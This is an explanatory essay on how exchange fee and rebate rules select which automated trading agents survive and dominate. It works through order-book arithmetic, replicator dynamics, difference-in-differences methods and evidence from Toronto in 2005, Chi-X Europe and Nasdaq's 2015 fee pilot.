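# How platform rules select which automated agents come to dominate

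## How a platform rule changes which automated agents are active

A platform rule is a condition that a platform's operator sets for everyone who acts there, such as a fee, a payment, a delay, a ranking or an entry requirement. Such rules exist on stock exchanges, online shops, marketplaces for AI agents, and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out based on the result of an event. On all of these platforms, automated agents act alongside people. An automated agent is software that acts without a person approving each action. It may be a fixed trading program or a language model that can search, pay and make agreements through software tools.

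A platform rule changes which agents can afford to stay because it changes what they earn. A trading program that loses a tenth of a cent per share on its trades still makes money if the exchange pays it a quarter of a cent per share, but loses money once the exchange stops paying. Operators usually write rules to attract business or raise revenue, but the rules change the mix of agents whether or not the operators intend it. Much of the best evidence comes from stock exchanges, which record every order and sometimes change a rule for some stocks but not others.

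### Order books, fees and rebates

A modern stock exchange keeps an electronic order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that no one has accepted yet. The trader who posts an offer is called the maker, and the trader who accepts it is called the taker. *Subsidizing Liquidity*, a study of the Toronto Stock Exchange, describes the usual rule, called price-time priority, under which the best-priced offers trade first and, among offers at the same price, the oldest trades first. A small book might look like this:

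| Side | Price | Shares | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.03 | 300 | D |
| Sell | $10.02 | 200 | C (posted later) |
| Sell | $10.02 | 100 | B (posted earlier) |
| Buy | $10.00 | 200 | A |
| Buy | $9.99 | 400 | E |

The best price to buy from a maker is $10.02 and the best price to sell to one is $10.00. The two-cent gap is the spread, and the midpoint is $10.01. A taker who now buys 200 shares gets 100 from B and 100 from C and pays $2,004. That is one cent a share more than the midpoint, which the makers earn for waiting.

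The exchange adds its own charge to the price. Under the most common arrangement, maker-taker pricing, it charges the taker a fee and passes most of it to the maker as a rebate. US law limits the fee to 30 cents per 100 shares for stocks priced at $1 or more, according to the law firm Katten's *SEC Revises Tick Size, Access Fees and Round Lot Definition*. The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), found that many exchanges charge at or near that limit to fund rebates, and estimated that an exchange keeps about two cents per 100 shares. In the example, the taker of 200 shares pays a fee of 60 cents, B and C receive 56 cents between them, and the exchange keeps four. The fee raises the taker's price from the $10.02 shown on the screen to $10.023 per share. In 2024 the SEC voted to lower the limit to ten cents per 100 shares, but its *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive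 Relief* (2026) put off compliance until November 2027, so the higher limit still applies.

Exchanges pay higher rebates per share to makers that trade more, which raises the earnings of large makers relative to small ones. IEX's *Breaking Down the SEC Plan on Exchange Fees* argues that only a small number of firms may trade enough to reach the top rebate tiers, though IEX runs an exchange that competes with the ones it criticises.

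A maker's main risk is adverse selection, the loss from trading with someone better informed or faster. Suppose the taker who bought from C had seen good news about the company a moment earlier, and the midpoint then rises from $10.01 to $10.06. C has sold shares for $10.02 that are now worth $10.06, a loss of four cents a share. If the taker had been uninformed and the midpoint had stayed at $10.01, C would have gained one cent a share.

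In this example, a rebate determines which makers survive. Without one, C breaks even when one trade in five is with an informed taker, because four gains of one cent offset one loss of four cents. A rebate of 0.28 cents a share raises the gain to 1.28 cents and cuts the loss to 3.72 cents, so C breaks even with slightly more than one informed trade in four. A maker with slow programs that trades with informed takers 22% of the time earns about 0.18 cents a share with the rebate and loses 0.1 cents without it. If the exchange abolishes the rebate and nothing else changes, this maker has to improve or leave.

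Makers' prices may well change too, though. *Subsidizing Liquidity* reports an argument by the economists Angel, Harris and Spatt that competing makers will pass a rebate on to takers through better prices until its effect disappears. It also cites a reply by Foucault, Kadan and Kandel, who point out that prices move in fixed steps. If the smallest step is one cent, C cannot improve an offer by 0.28 cents, and the makers keep some of the rebate.

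### Four explanations for the same count

Suppose 60 agents on an exchange send and cancel orders at very high speed. The exchange puts a fee on cancelled orders, and a month later only 40 agents behave this way. At least four things could have happened to the other 20.

| Channel | What the 20 agents did | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Shut down, because the fee exceeded their profit | Records that follow each agent over time |
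| Adaptation | Stayed, but now cancel fewer orders | Each agent's behaviour before and after the fee |
| Relocation | Moved to an exchange without the fee | Trading records from rival exchanges |
| Disguise | Carried on through new accounts or another firm's account | Records of who controls each account |

Selection is a change in the mix of agents that occurs because some enter, grow or are copied while others shrink or leave. If 20 agents leave and 20 of a different type arrive, the mix changes even though the total does not. This is why the turnover of market makers after Nasdaq cut a rebate in 2015 matters more than their number. With AI agents, people outside the platform do some of the selecting. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that the choices of developers, consumers and regulators influence which models people use, ban or copy. It also distinguishes selection pressure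 from competitive pressure, since agents can compete hard in a setting where none of them can change.

Adaptation is a change in the behaviour of agents that stay. The Toronto researchers could observe it because the exchange gave them an identifier for the source of each order, 2,833 in total. They saw that accounts typical of small private investors shifted from posting offers towards accepting them after a rebate was introduced. A count of accounts would not have shown this shift. Whether a change is adaptation or selection can depend on whether one counts firms or programs. If a trading firm replaces its program with a copy of a rival's, the firm has adapted, but among programs the rival's type has become more common and the discarded type less common.

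To a platform's operator, an agent that has moved to another platform looks the same as one that has stopped operating. Cardella, Hao and Kalcheva, whose work the Toronto study cites, found that a US exchange's trading volume depends on its total fee relative to those of other exchanges. An operator that uses a fee to drive off harmful agents may therefore improve its own market but shift the harm to users of another.

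Disguise is the hardest to detect, because the agent has a reason to hide. But ordinary routing can also obscure who is trading, even when no one means to deceive. Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues wrote *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (2014) for the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which had unusually good access to data. They still warned that their count might miss high-frequency firms, whose programs send and cancel orders within fractions of a second, when those firms traded through another member of the exchange. An agent that wanted to escape a fee or a ban could hide in the same way.

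The four channels can operate together, and they call for different responses. A rule changes behaviour when agents adapt to it, but it may change only the records when they relocate or hide.

### How a small advantage becomes a large share

For selection there is a simple piece of mathematics, the replicator equation. Biologists and game theorists use it to follow the shares of competing types from one round to the next. In words, a type's next share is its present share times its growth factor, divided by the average growth factor of the whole population. In symbols,

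p′ = p × g / G

where p is the present share, p′ the next share, g the type's growth factor and G the average of all growth factors, with each type weighted by its share. A growth factor of 1.1 means that the type expands by 10% in a round. A type grows in share whenever g is larger than G. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces the continuous version of the equation to Taylor and Jonker in 1978 and Zeeman in 1979.

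If two types of agent start with 50% each and have growth factors of 1.1 and 0.9, the average growth factor in the first round is 1.0, so the faster-growing type's share rises to 0.5 × 1.1 / 1.0, or 55%. In the second round the average is 1.01, because that type now makes up more of the population, and its share reaches 59.9%. Its share is 73% after five rounds and about 88% after ten. These later shares can be calculated directly, because the ratio between the two shares is multiplied by 1.1/0.9 each round, or by about 7.4 over ten rounds.

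A platform rule works by changing the growth factors. Suppose a new message fee lowers the first type's factor from 1.1 to 0.8 and does not affect the second type, which sends few messages. If both types start again with equal shares, the first type now holds about 24% after ten rounds.

The shares depend only on relative growth, so one type of agent can come to dominate a platform even as the total number of agents falls. Growth factors of 0.88 and 0.72 produce the same path to 88%, although both types are now shrinking and the dominant one ends with little more than a quarter of its original numbers.

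Selection can favor the more successful type at every step and still leave everyone poorer. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which each player can cooperate or defect, a player always earns more by defecting, but two cooperators earn more than two defectors. Suppose two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. In a population with 90% cooperators, cooperators average 2.7 and defectors 4.6. If each type's numbers are multiplied by its average earnings every round, the cooperators' share falls to 84% after one round and keeps falling. Average earnings fall from near 3 towards 1.

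The equation depends on strong assumptions. Weirich's *Replicator Dynamics* lists them: the population is infinite, so chance has no effect; any member is equally likely to meet any other; and each offspring has one parent and follows that parent's strategy. When social scientists apply the equation to people, imitation can replace reproduction. On a platform, an operator can fill the same role by copying a profitable program or giving it more money, though whether AI systems evolve in the full biological sense is in dispute. Real platforms break several of the assumptions, since they may have only a dozen important agents, the agents adapt, and programmers invent new types. The equation is best read as describing what selection alone would do.

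### What it means to dominate

One kind of agent can dominate a platform by its share of orders, trading volume, profit or surviving agents, and these shares can differ widely. Bouveret and colleagues measured high-frequency trading in two ways, using 100 stocks from nine EU countries in May 2013. One counted all the trading of firms whose main business was high-frequency trading. The other counted any trader, including an investment bank, that changed or cancelled its orders fast enough.

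| Share of activity, May 2013 | Specialist firms | All fast traders |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 58% | 76% |
| Number of trades | 30% | 49% |
| Value traded | 24% | 43% |

The specialist firms sent most of the orders but accounted for less than a quarter of the money that changed hands. Whether they dominated therefore depends on whether the concern is the load on an exchange's computers or where investors' money went. The figures are old, but the gap comes from the way these firms trade, which involves cancelling most of the orders they post. The figures also don't measure shares of profit. A program that trades rarely, and only when it has information that others lack, could have a tiny share of volume and a large share of the gains.

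Some type of agent will come out ahead even if no type is better, so a type's share of the survivors should be compared with what chance alone would produce. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran populations of 20 language-model agents in which copies of surviving agents replaced the ones that went bankrupt. Under one payment rule, the descendants of a single founder made up 93% of the final population on average, and under another rule 47%. They also ran a version with no payments, in which they removed agents at random, and the leading founder's descendants still grew from 5% to 32% of the population. Without that comparison, an observer could easily credit the second rule with the whole rise from 5% to 47%.

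### Benign agents

Whether it matters which agents dominate depends on what they do to other users. A benign agent profits by providing what the platform exists to provide, not by imposing losses on other users. This definition depends on the source of the profit, not on the agent's speed, its design or its owner's intentions. That source can be hard to determine, as it is for a fast market maker, a firm that continually posts offers to buy and to sell.

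Suppose a fast maker, F, joins the order book and offers shares at $10.01. Takers who reach the offer pay a cent less than before. F earns only the rebate on these sales, but that is enough because F watches other markets and withdraws its offer as soon as news arrives. A slower trader who aims for $10.01 may find the offer gone and pay $10.02 to C. The slower trader would have paid that price without F anyway, so F has so far helped some takers and harmed none.

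C's position has worsened, however. F takes most of the harmless trades and avoids the dangerous ones, so a larger part of the orders reaching C comes from informed takers. If that part rises from 15% to 30%, C goes from a profit of 0.53 cents a share to a loss of 0.22 cents, by the earlier arithmetic. If B and C give up as a result, the next offer is D's at $10.03, and a slow trader who misses F pays a cent more than before F arrived. If F's offer is there for nine orders in ten, takers are still better off by 0.8 cents a share on average.

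European data suggest that vanishing offers are common. Makers often post the same order on several exchanges and cancel the duplicates when one of them trades. EIMF's *Multi-venue trading increases liquidity in EU equity markets despite duplicate orders* summarises an ESMA study which found that trading across several exchanges had increased liquidity, the ease of trading quickly near the current price. But the study also found that 20% of orders were duplicates, and that traders immediately cancelled 24% of those. According to Next Finance's *Multi venue trading increases* (2016), the figure for high-frequency traders was 28%. A slower investor who added up the offers across exchanges would have overestimated what was for sale.

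F's market making is benign under the definition, because F earns its money by offering a better price, and C's losses go to informed takers, not to F. F's trading is not benign when it uses its speed as a taker. If news raises the stock's value to $10.06 and F buys C's outdated offer at $10.02 before C can cancel it, F gains the four cents that C loses and provides nothing in return. A rule that rewards speed in general rewards both strategies, and one firm can use both within the same second. It therefore makes more sense to apply "benign" to a strategy than to a company, and to look at what slower makers and slower takers pay as well as at the average spread.

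### Comparing groups before and after a change

To say what a rule did, one has to know what would have happened without it. Spreads may narrow after a fee change because of the fee, or because the whole market calmed down that month. Several of the best studies of exchanges deal with this through difference-in-differences. The researcher takes a treated group, to which the new rule applies, and a control group, to which it does not, and compares the change in one with the change in the other:

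effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose the average spread falls from 10 cents to 7 in the stocks with the new fee and from 12 cents to 11 in the rest. The spread fell by three cents in the stocks with the fee, but one cent of that probably reflects a market-wide change, so the estimated effect of the fee is a two-cent reduction. The groups' different starting levels do not affect this estimate.

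*Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) explains the method with a famous example from labour economics. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992, while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. Card and Krueger compared fast-food employment in the two states in February and November, and treated Pennsylvania's change as the change New Jersey would have had without the increase.

The method depends on that last step, an assumption economists call parallel trends. *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) states that, without treatment, outcomes for the treated units would have changed by the same amount as outcomes for the untreated ones. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether outcomes in the two groups moved together before the rule changed, which *Generalizing Difference-in-Differences to Non-Canonical Settings* (2024) notes is a partial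 test. They can also choose a control group that resembles the treated one. The Toronto researchers paired each treated stock with an untreated one of similar price, company size and degree of competition among makers.

Relocation is a particular problem for this method. Suppose the treated stocks and the control stocks each have ten makers, and a new fee drives two makers from the treated stocks to the control stocks on the same exchange. The treated group has lost two and the control group has gained two, so the formula gives an effect of minus four, twice the number that moved. The method also yields an average for the group. It can show that a fee reduced cancellations, but a researcher needs records of individual agents to tell whether the heavy cancellers left or began cancelling less.

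Studying any rule change means finding out exactly what the operator changed and for whom, which agents left and where they went, which agents grew and by what measure, what the agents that stayed did differently, and which other users gained or lost.

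## Introducing a rebate: Toronto in 2005 and Chi-X Europe in 2007

Whether a rebate helps makers survive depends on how much of it they pass on to takers through better prices. If competition makes them pass on all of it, the rebate has no effect on which agents stay. Economists have worked out when this should happen. In 2005, the Toronto Stock Exchange introduced a rebate for some stocks and not others, which provided a good test.

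### Why a rebate might change nothing

Suppose a maker sells a share at a posted price a and receives a rebate r. The taker pays the posted price plus a fee f, and the exchange keeps the difference, c = f − r. Suppose also that competition pushes the amount a maker receives down to n, which just covers the maker's costs and risks. Then

a + r = n, so a = n − r

and the taker pays

a + f = n − r + f = n + c

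The taker's full price depends on what the exchange keeps, c, but not on the rebate. In the table below, makers need to receive $10.02 a share and the exchange keeps 0.05 cents.

| Arrangement | Posted price | Maker receives | Taker pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rebate, taker fee of 0.05 cents | $10.0200 | $10.0200 | $10.0205 |
| Rebate of 0.25 cents, taker fee of 0.30 cents | $10.0175 | $10.0200 | $10.0205 |
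| Same rebate and fee, but prices in whole cents | $10.0200 | $10.0225 | $10.0230 |

The first two rows differ only in the posted price, by a quarter of a cent. An investor who looked only at the screen would think the rebate had made the stock cheaper to buy.

Colliard and Foucault (2011), in *Trading Fees and Efficiency in Limit Order Markets*, reached the same result in a fuller model. Their traders arrive one at a time and choose whether to post an offer, accept someone else's, or go to a dealer outside the exchange. Posting gets a better price but carries the risk that nobody accepts. When the exchange cuts its charge to makers and raises its charge to takers by the same amount, makers improve their prices until takers pay what they paid before. Traders' gains and the pace of trading don't change.

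The total fee does matter in their model, and lowering it can even leave investors worse off on average. A lower total fee increases the gains from each trade, but it can also lead makers to hold out for prices that fewer takers will accept, so investors may trade less often. A study of rebates therefore has to separate changes in the split from changes in the total, which exchanges often make at the same time.

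### Two reasons the split can matter

Colliard and Foucault assume that a maker can post any price, including $10.0175. With the one-cent steps in the third row of the table, the next price below $10.02 is $10.01. Even with the rebate, that would leave the maker with less than the $10.02 it needs. The posted price therefore stays at $10.02, the maker keeps the whole rebate, and the taker pays a quarter of a cent more than before.

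*Liquidity Cycles and Make/Take Fees in Electronic Markets* (Foucault, Kadan and Kandel, 2013) models this friction. In the model, each trade uses up an offer, makers race to post the next one, and takers then race to accept it. To win, traders have to watch the market, which is demanding even for computers because a program may have to follow hundreds of stocks at once. If makers are slow to replace offers, takers spend much of their time with nothing to accept. The exchange can speed up trading by shifting some of its charge from makers to takers, because a bigger reward for posting first gives makers a reason to watch more closely. A rebate is the exchange's best policy when makers are few compared with takers, or when watching the market is much harder for makers than for takers.

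Better technology can leave the makers that a rebate attracts worse off. If it becomes easier for them to watch the market, the exchange no longer needs to pay them as much, so it raises their fee and lowers the takers'. An exchange that wants as much trading as possible rewards whichever side is slower to respond, so it may favor one kind of agent only while that kind is scarce.

The sums are large enough to be worth competing for. Foucault and colleagues estimated that NYSE Arca, a US exchange, transferred about $1 billion a year from takers to makers in 2009, compared with charging both sides equally. That estimate counts only fees, so the real transfer was much smaller if makers passed most of the money back through better prices.

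The other friction comes from brokers' flat commissions. Many investors pay their broker the same amount, such as $9.99 a trade, whether they post an offer or accept one. They see the posted prices but not the separate taker fee or rebate. Brolley and Malinova (2012), in *Maker-Taker Fees and Informed Trading in a Low-Latency Limit Order Market*, modelled a market in which fast professional makers receive the rebate directly, while ordinary investors pay a flat fee equal to the average exchange fee on their trades.

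When the rebate rises in this model, the fast makers compete by narrowing the spread. Accepting an offer now looks cheaper to an investor on a flat commission, so some investors who used to post offers start accepting them. Others stop trading. Brokers pay the taker fee more often and raise their commissions to cover it, but the spread falls by more than commissions rise, so the investors who still trade pay less overall. With a large enough rebate, investors stop posting offers and the fast makers do all the market making. Beyond that point a higher rebate has no effect, because the average exchange fee that investors pay through their brokers is the taker fee.

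The investors who switch from posting offers to accepting them also reduce adverse selection, the makers' risk of trading with someone better informed. In the model, traders with the strongest information accept offers at once, before the price moves, and those with weaker information post offers and wait. The switchers therefore know less than the existing takers. Brolley and Malinova calculated that total gains from trade rise with the rebate, even after counting the investors who drop out. So a rule can increase total gains while moving ordinary investors out of the role of maker, and some of them out of the market.

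### The Toronto experiment

On 1 October 2005 the Toronto Stock Exchange began paying makers a rebate of $0.00275 a share and charging takers $0.004, but only in stocks that also traded on Nasdaq or the American Stock Exchange (AMEX). Until then, takers in every stock had paid 2 basis points (hundredths of 1%) of the value of the trade, and makers had paid and received nothing. The remaining stocks kept this system, with the taker fee reduced to about 1.8 basis points. *Subsidizing Liquidity*, by the economists Katya Malinova and Andreas Park, compares the two groups of stocks from two months before the change to two months after.

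The exchange gave no reason for its choice of stocks. Malinova and Park think it wanted to match Nasdaq, which had introduced similar pricing earlier that year and competed for trading in the same companies. The choice was not random, but nothing suggests that the exchange picked stocks because it expected their spreads to narrow.

The new pricing changed the total fee as well as the split. Under the old system the exchange's revenue per share rose with the share price, and under the new one it was a flat $0.004 − $0.00275 = $0.00125. The two totals are equal at the price p that solves

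p × (1/55 of 1%) = $0.00125

where 1/55 of 1% is the exact form of the 1.8 basis points. This gives p = 0.00125 × 5,500 = $6.875.

| Share price | Exchange keeps, old system | Exchange keeps, new system |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 0.055 cents | 0.125 cents |
| $6.875 | 0.125 cents | 0.125 cents |
| $30 | 0.545 cents | 0.125 cents |

For stocks priced near $6.875, the exchange kept about as much as it would have under the old system, and little changed except who paid. Malinova and Park selected 22 such fee-neutral stocks, priced between $4.36 and $12.05, from the 65 in the treated group. Of the rest, 23 were cheaper stocks whose total fee rose and 20 were more expensive stocks whose total fee fell.

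### Better prices and the same cost

The estimates below compare the fee-neutral stocks with their matched untreated stocks. The effective spread is twice the distance between the price of a trade and the midpoint, so it measures what takers pay and not just what makers quote. Adding two taker fees to the effective spread gives the cost of buying and then selling. Price impact is twice the distance the midpoint moves in the direction of the trade over the next five minutes. It indicates how much takers knew that makers did not.

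| Measure | Change, in basis points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted spread | −16.2 | 6.3 |
| Effective spread | −11.0 | 5.2 |
| Effective spread plus two taker fees | −1.5 | 5.6 |
| Price impact | −11.1 | 4.9 |
| Makers' revenue, including two rebates | +9.2 | 3.4 |

The quoted spread on these stocks had averaged about 52 basis points in July, so a fall of 16 was easy to see on a screen. Takers did not clearly benefit, because their fees rose by nearly as much as the effective spread fell. The remaining change of 1.5 basis points is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is what Colliard and Foucault predict, but the estimate is imprecise, and a fall of 12 basis points or a rise of 9 would also fit the data.

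Spreads adjusted despite fixed price steps, because an average spread can fall by a fraction of a step if makers quote the narrower of two spreads for more of the day. Makers had room to do this in Toronto, where the quoted spread on the fee-neutral stocks averaged about 3.5 cents. When a stock's spread is already as narrow as the rules allow, makers can't improve the price and would probably keep more of a rebate.

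The last two rows of the table contradict the neutrality argument. If only the fee split had changed and it had no effect, price impact and makers' revenue should have stayed the same. Instead, price impact fell because takers' trades became less informative, and makers earned more from those trades. A taker's full cost is the sum of the makers' revenue, the price impact and the exchange's total fee. Since the full cost and the total fee barely changed, makers kept the gain from the lower price impact. Under perfect competition, they would have passed it on to takers.

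Trading in the fee-neutral stocks may have increased. Their dollar volume rose by roughly 38% relative to their matches, but the estimate is only weakly distinguishable from zero. Some of that volume could also have moved from the US exchanges that traded the same companies. In a similar case, *Trading Structure, Liquidity Rebates and Market Quality* (Declerck and Moinas, 2009) examined changes that Euronext Amsterdam made in 2004 to its separate fees for posting and accepting offers, and found an effect on liquidity but none on volume.

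### Who changed behaviour in Toronto

Flat commissions could explain why takers became less informed. To test this, Malinova and Park looked at retail traders, the small private investors who usually pay flat commissions. The exchange's data did not label these traders, so they classed an identifier as retail if more than 1% of its trades were for fewer than 100 shares and no more than 10% of its selling was short sales (sales of borrowed shares). This gave them 337 retail identifiers.

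Retail traders had done 44% of their volume in the fee-neutral stocks by posting offers. That share fell by 2.3 percentage points relative to the matched stocks, while the value of their trades as takers rose by about a third. Other traders showed no clear shift from posting to accepting. Retail traders also had much less information to begin with. In July, their trades as takers in these stocks had a price impact of 24 basis points, against 55 for everyone else. More retail taking would therefore make the average taker less dangerous to a maker, as Brolley and Malinova predict. But the test can't show whether the switchers knew less than existing takers because they had been posting offers or because they were retail traders.

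The study found no redistribution from retail traders to makers, although Canadian newspapers said that rebates had this effect. It measured each group's costs as takers minus its revenue as makers, including all fees and rebates, and found no significant change for retail traders and no significant difference between them and other traders. The calculation assumes that retail traders paid the exchange's fees themselves, but their brokers paid them. Because the new pricing was a one-year trial, some brokers may have left commissions unchanged and absorbed the cost. Retail traders would then have gained at their brokers' expense.

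This is mostly evidence of adaptation, and most of the traders who adapted were probably people, not automated agents. Some selection may still be hidden, because brokers often send many clients' orders through one identifier. If clients who posted offers left and clients who accepted them arrived, the identifier's behaviour would change even though no individual client had changed behaviour.

The study did not track which makers entered or left, but it shows that market making became more profitable, which should attract new makers. High-frequency trading was still new in Toronto in 2005, and *Subsidizing Liquidity* suggests that gains like these encouraged specialist firms to enter later. If so, their competition would have reduced the gains, and takers today may receive a larger share of a rebate than they did then.

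The result also comes from studying one exchange alone. Malinova and Park (2014) noted in a letter to Canada's securities regulators that brokers can choose among several exchanges with different rebates. A broker that charges a flat commission keeps the rebate on its client's order, so it gains by sending the order to the exchange with the highest rebate. The letter cites research by Battalio, Corwin and Jennings, who found that four popular US retail brokers appeared to do this. Orders posted on high-rebate exchanges were less likely to trade and more exposed to adverse selection. A comparison of Toronto stocks with one another would not show any of these effects.

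### A fast market maker on a new exchange

The evidence of entry comes from Europe, where new trading platforms began to compete with the national exchanges in 2007. One of them, Chi-X, offered low fees and paid rebates to makers. Menkveld (2013), in *High frequency trading and the new market makers*, studied a single large high-frequency trader that was active both on Chi-X and on an established exchange. The exchange was Euronext and the stocks were the large Dutch companies in the main index, according to an earlier version of the paper, *High Frequency Trading and the New-Market Makers*.

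The firm took part in 64.4% of trades on Chi-X and 8.1% of those on Euronext. On both, about four in five of its trades came from offers it posted, so it was mainly a maker. By the measures discussed earlier, it clearly dominated Chi-X, although it accounted for about a third of all buying and selling there, since each trade has two sides and the firm was on one of them.

These shares also allow a rough estimate of Chi-X's size. The firm did about half of its trades on each exchange, so for every 1,000 trades on Euronext, it took part in 81 there and about 81 on Chi-X. If those 81 were 64.4% of the trades on Chi-X, Chi-X had about 126 trades in total, or 11% of the trades on the two exchanges combined. Other established exchanges also lost business in this period. Colliard and Foucault put the London Stock Exchange's share of trading in Britain's 100 largest listed companies at about 80%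 in 2007 and 60% in 2009, though Chi-X was only one of the rivals that gained the lost share.

The firm profited by making very small gains many times. Menkveld reports 1,397 trades per stock per day and a gross profit of €0.88 per trade, or about €1,230 per stock per day. The firm earned money on the spread and lost some of it on its inventory, the shares it had bought and not yet sold, or sold and not yet bought back. A maker can't choose when others accept its offers, so it often has a position when the price moves against it. The firm used Euronext to get rid of such positions. Menkveld found that its returns relative to risk were very sensitive to the assumed cost of its capital.

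Foucault and colleagues cite a 2010 draft of Menkveld's study in which rebates made up about 15% of what the firm earned on the spread after fees. Rebates must have been a larger share of its final profit, because inventory losses reduced those earnings. For illustration, if a maker earns €1.00 on the spread, including €0.15 in rebates, and loses €0.40 on inventory, the rebate is a quarter of the remaining €0.60. Without it, the maker would still earn €0.45. If inventory losses were €0.90 instead, the maker would lose €0.05 without the rebate and could not stay in the market.

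### Did the rebate bring the firm in?

The case for the rebate is that the firm did what a rebate pays for. It posted many offers and traded far more on Chi-X than the exchange's size would suggest. In the algebra above, makers gain nothing from a rebate because competition forces them down to n, and the posted price adjusts by the full rebate. But this firm took part in nearly two-thirds of all trades on Chi-X, so it may have faced few rivals there and kept more of the rebate, although makers on Euronext would still have limited the prices it could charge.

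But 85% of the firm's earnings on the spread came from elsewhere, and the rebate was not the only difference between Chi-X and Euronext. Menkveld credits low fees in general. The firm was the taker in about a fifth of its trades, so a low taker fee would have helped it too. It could also unload shares on Euronext, which made it less risky to post offers on a small exchange where few takers might come along to trade in the other direction. Arriving early may also have helped, because under price-time priority a maker on a new exchange has no older offers to wait behind.

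Toronto changed its fees for some stocks and kept the rest of the exchange the same, but Chi-X launched with its fees, technology and empty order book together, so no comparison group separates these causes. A study of one firm also can't show how many others considered the same rebate and stayed out. The evidence is consistent with the rebate making entry more attractive to a fast market maker that already had other reasons to come, but it is too weak to show that the firm would have stayed out without the rebate.

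Menkveld concludes that the success of Chi-X, in turn, "critically depended" on this firm's participation. A new exchange has to show good prices before takers will send it orders, and one program that posts offers all day can supply those prices. The operator of a new exchange therefore has a strong reason to write rules that suit such a firm, and the firm gains influence over which exchanges survive.

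The firm's business relied on both Chi-X and Euronext, where it still did half its trading. Its entry does not show that slower makers left, since its share of trades on Euronext was only 8.1%.

By 2014 the worry in Canada was instead about ending rebates. Malinova and Park told regulators considering a trial ban that electronic traders reportedly supplied most of the offers in frequently traded stocks. Some of them might stop if that happened, and it was unclear who would replace them. Nasdaq tested part of that question the next year by cutting its rebate in a small group of stocks.

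## Cutting a rebate: Nasdaq in 2015

On 2 February 2015, Nasdaq cut its taker fee from 30 cents to 5 cents per 100 shares in 14 heavily traded stocks. It cut the makers' rebate in the same stocks from about 29 cents to 4 cents, and kept the old schedule for all others. Nasdaq retained about one cent per 100 shares before and after, so the experiment changed the split of the fee but not the total. Toronto's fee-neutral stocks had gone through nearly the same change in reverse, with a new rebate worth 27.5 cents per 100 shares. Nasdaq also reported what its largest makers did next, so its experiment is the most direct evidence on whether a rebate determines which automated firms lead a market.

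Nasdaq wanted to win trades back from dark pools, private trading systems that do not display their offers. According to *The Impact of Make-Take Fees on Market Efficiency* (Black, 2016), the exchange blamed high taker fees for driving traders to dark pools, and it chose stocks with a lot of off-exchange trading for the pilot. Seven were listed on Nasdaq, including American Airlines and GoPro, and seven on the New York Stock Exchange, including Bank of America and Twitter. Since Nasdaq did not pick them at random, other stocks might respond differently. *Access Fee Pilot Program* (Comerford and Ito, 2015), an analysis for the broker Instinet, warned against applying the results to thinly traded stocks.

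The experiment ended after four months. Takers had sent Nasdaq slightly more orders, but the exchange had lost market share, and its offers were less often the best available.

### New leaders among the makers

Nasdaq's second report on the experiment tracked the firms that led the market before the cut and those that led it afterwards. The figures are shares of liquidity provided, which is the makers' side of trading.

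| Group of makers | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Top five before the cut, test stocks | 44.5% | 28.7% |
| Top five before the cut, control stocks | 45.6% | 45.0% |
| Top five after the cut, test stocks | 29.7% | 41.5% |

The makers that led before the cut lost more than a third of their share in the test stocks. A different set of firms led after it. A measure of concentration would not have shown this turnover, because the combined share of the top five makers fell only from 44.5% to 41.5%.

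The report also describes two unnamed firms. Firm A cut its orders by 99.9%. Firm B, which had a very different strategy, cut its orders by 95%, so the rebate mattered to more than one kind of maker.

The old leaders would probably have lost some share even if Nasdaq had changed nothing. Suppose ten market makers each have a long-run share of 8%, but in any month luck raises five of them to 10% and lowers the other five to 6%. The top five in January hold 50% between them. If luck falls at random again in February, those same five will hold 40% on average, even though no firm has changed what it does. This effect, called regression to the mean, also makes February's top five appear to have risen from about 40% to 50%.

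The control stocks show how large this effect was. Their leaders before the cut were also the winners of a particular period, so luck should have deserted them just as often, but their share fell by only 0.6 percentage points. The estimated effect of the new schedule on the old leaders is therefore

(28.7 − 44.5) − (45.0 − 45.6) = −15.2 percentage points

Chance probably explains little of the new leaders' 11.8-point gain either. If makers' ranks had been changing much by chance in early 2015, the leaders in the control stocks would have slipped further. This assumes that ranks are normally about equally stable in the two groups of stocks.

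The group of leading takers barely changed. Their fee had fallen by as much as the makers' rebate, but a lower fee doesn't make takers unprofitable, so it gave them no reason to leave. Their stability also makes it less likely that an unrelated event had disrupted trading firms in general.

The makers reacted quickly, and by March Comerford and Ito were citing a fall in the top five's share from 45% to 28%. Markets Media's *Early Results of Nasdaq Fee Pilot Inconclusive* (2015) reports that the broker ITG found high-frequency traders had responded fastest and most negatively, while the experiment had attracted little interest from anyone else. A firm whose program calculates the expected profit on each order can stop posting as soon as the fee schedule changes.

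### How a rebate keeps a strategy in business

Suppose that, before any rebate, maker P loses 10 cents per 100 shares and maker Q earns 2 cents. P might post at prices so competitive that they don't cover its losses to informed takers, while Q posts only when a trade is likely to be profitable. The table shows their profit per 100 shares at different rebates.

| Rebate | Maker P | Maker Q |
|---|---|---|
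| 29 cents (Nasdaq before the cut) | +19 | +31 |
| 4 cents (Nasdaq during the experiment) | −6 | +6 |
| None | −10 | +2 |

Both makers survive under the old schedule, but only Q survives under the new one. P does not survive with any rebate below 10 cents.

Q earns more per share under every schedule, but P can dominate if it trades more. If P trades a million shares a day and Q trades 200,000, P earns $1,900 a day and Q earns $620 under the old rebate. Under the new rebate, P loses $600 a day and Q earns $120. A high rebate favours strategies that trade large volumes at a slim margin or a loss before the rebate, and these strategies lose the most when the exchange cuts it.

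P could try to recover the lost rebate by raising its offer price. But US stocks trade in steps of one cent, so the smallest increase is worth 100 cents on 100 shares, four times the 25 cents that P lost. If P raises its price by a cent while other makers keep theirs, its offers will rarely trade. Fixed price steps, which can stop makers from passing on a new rebate, therefore also make it hard for them to recover a lost one.

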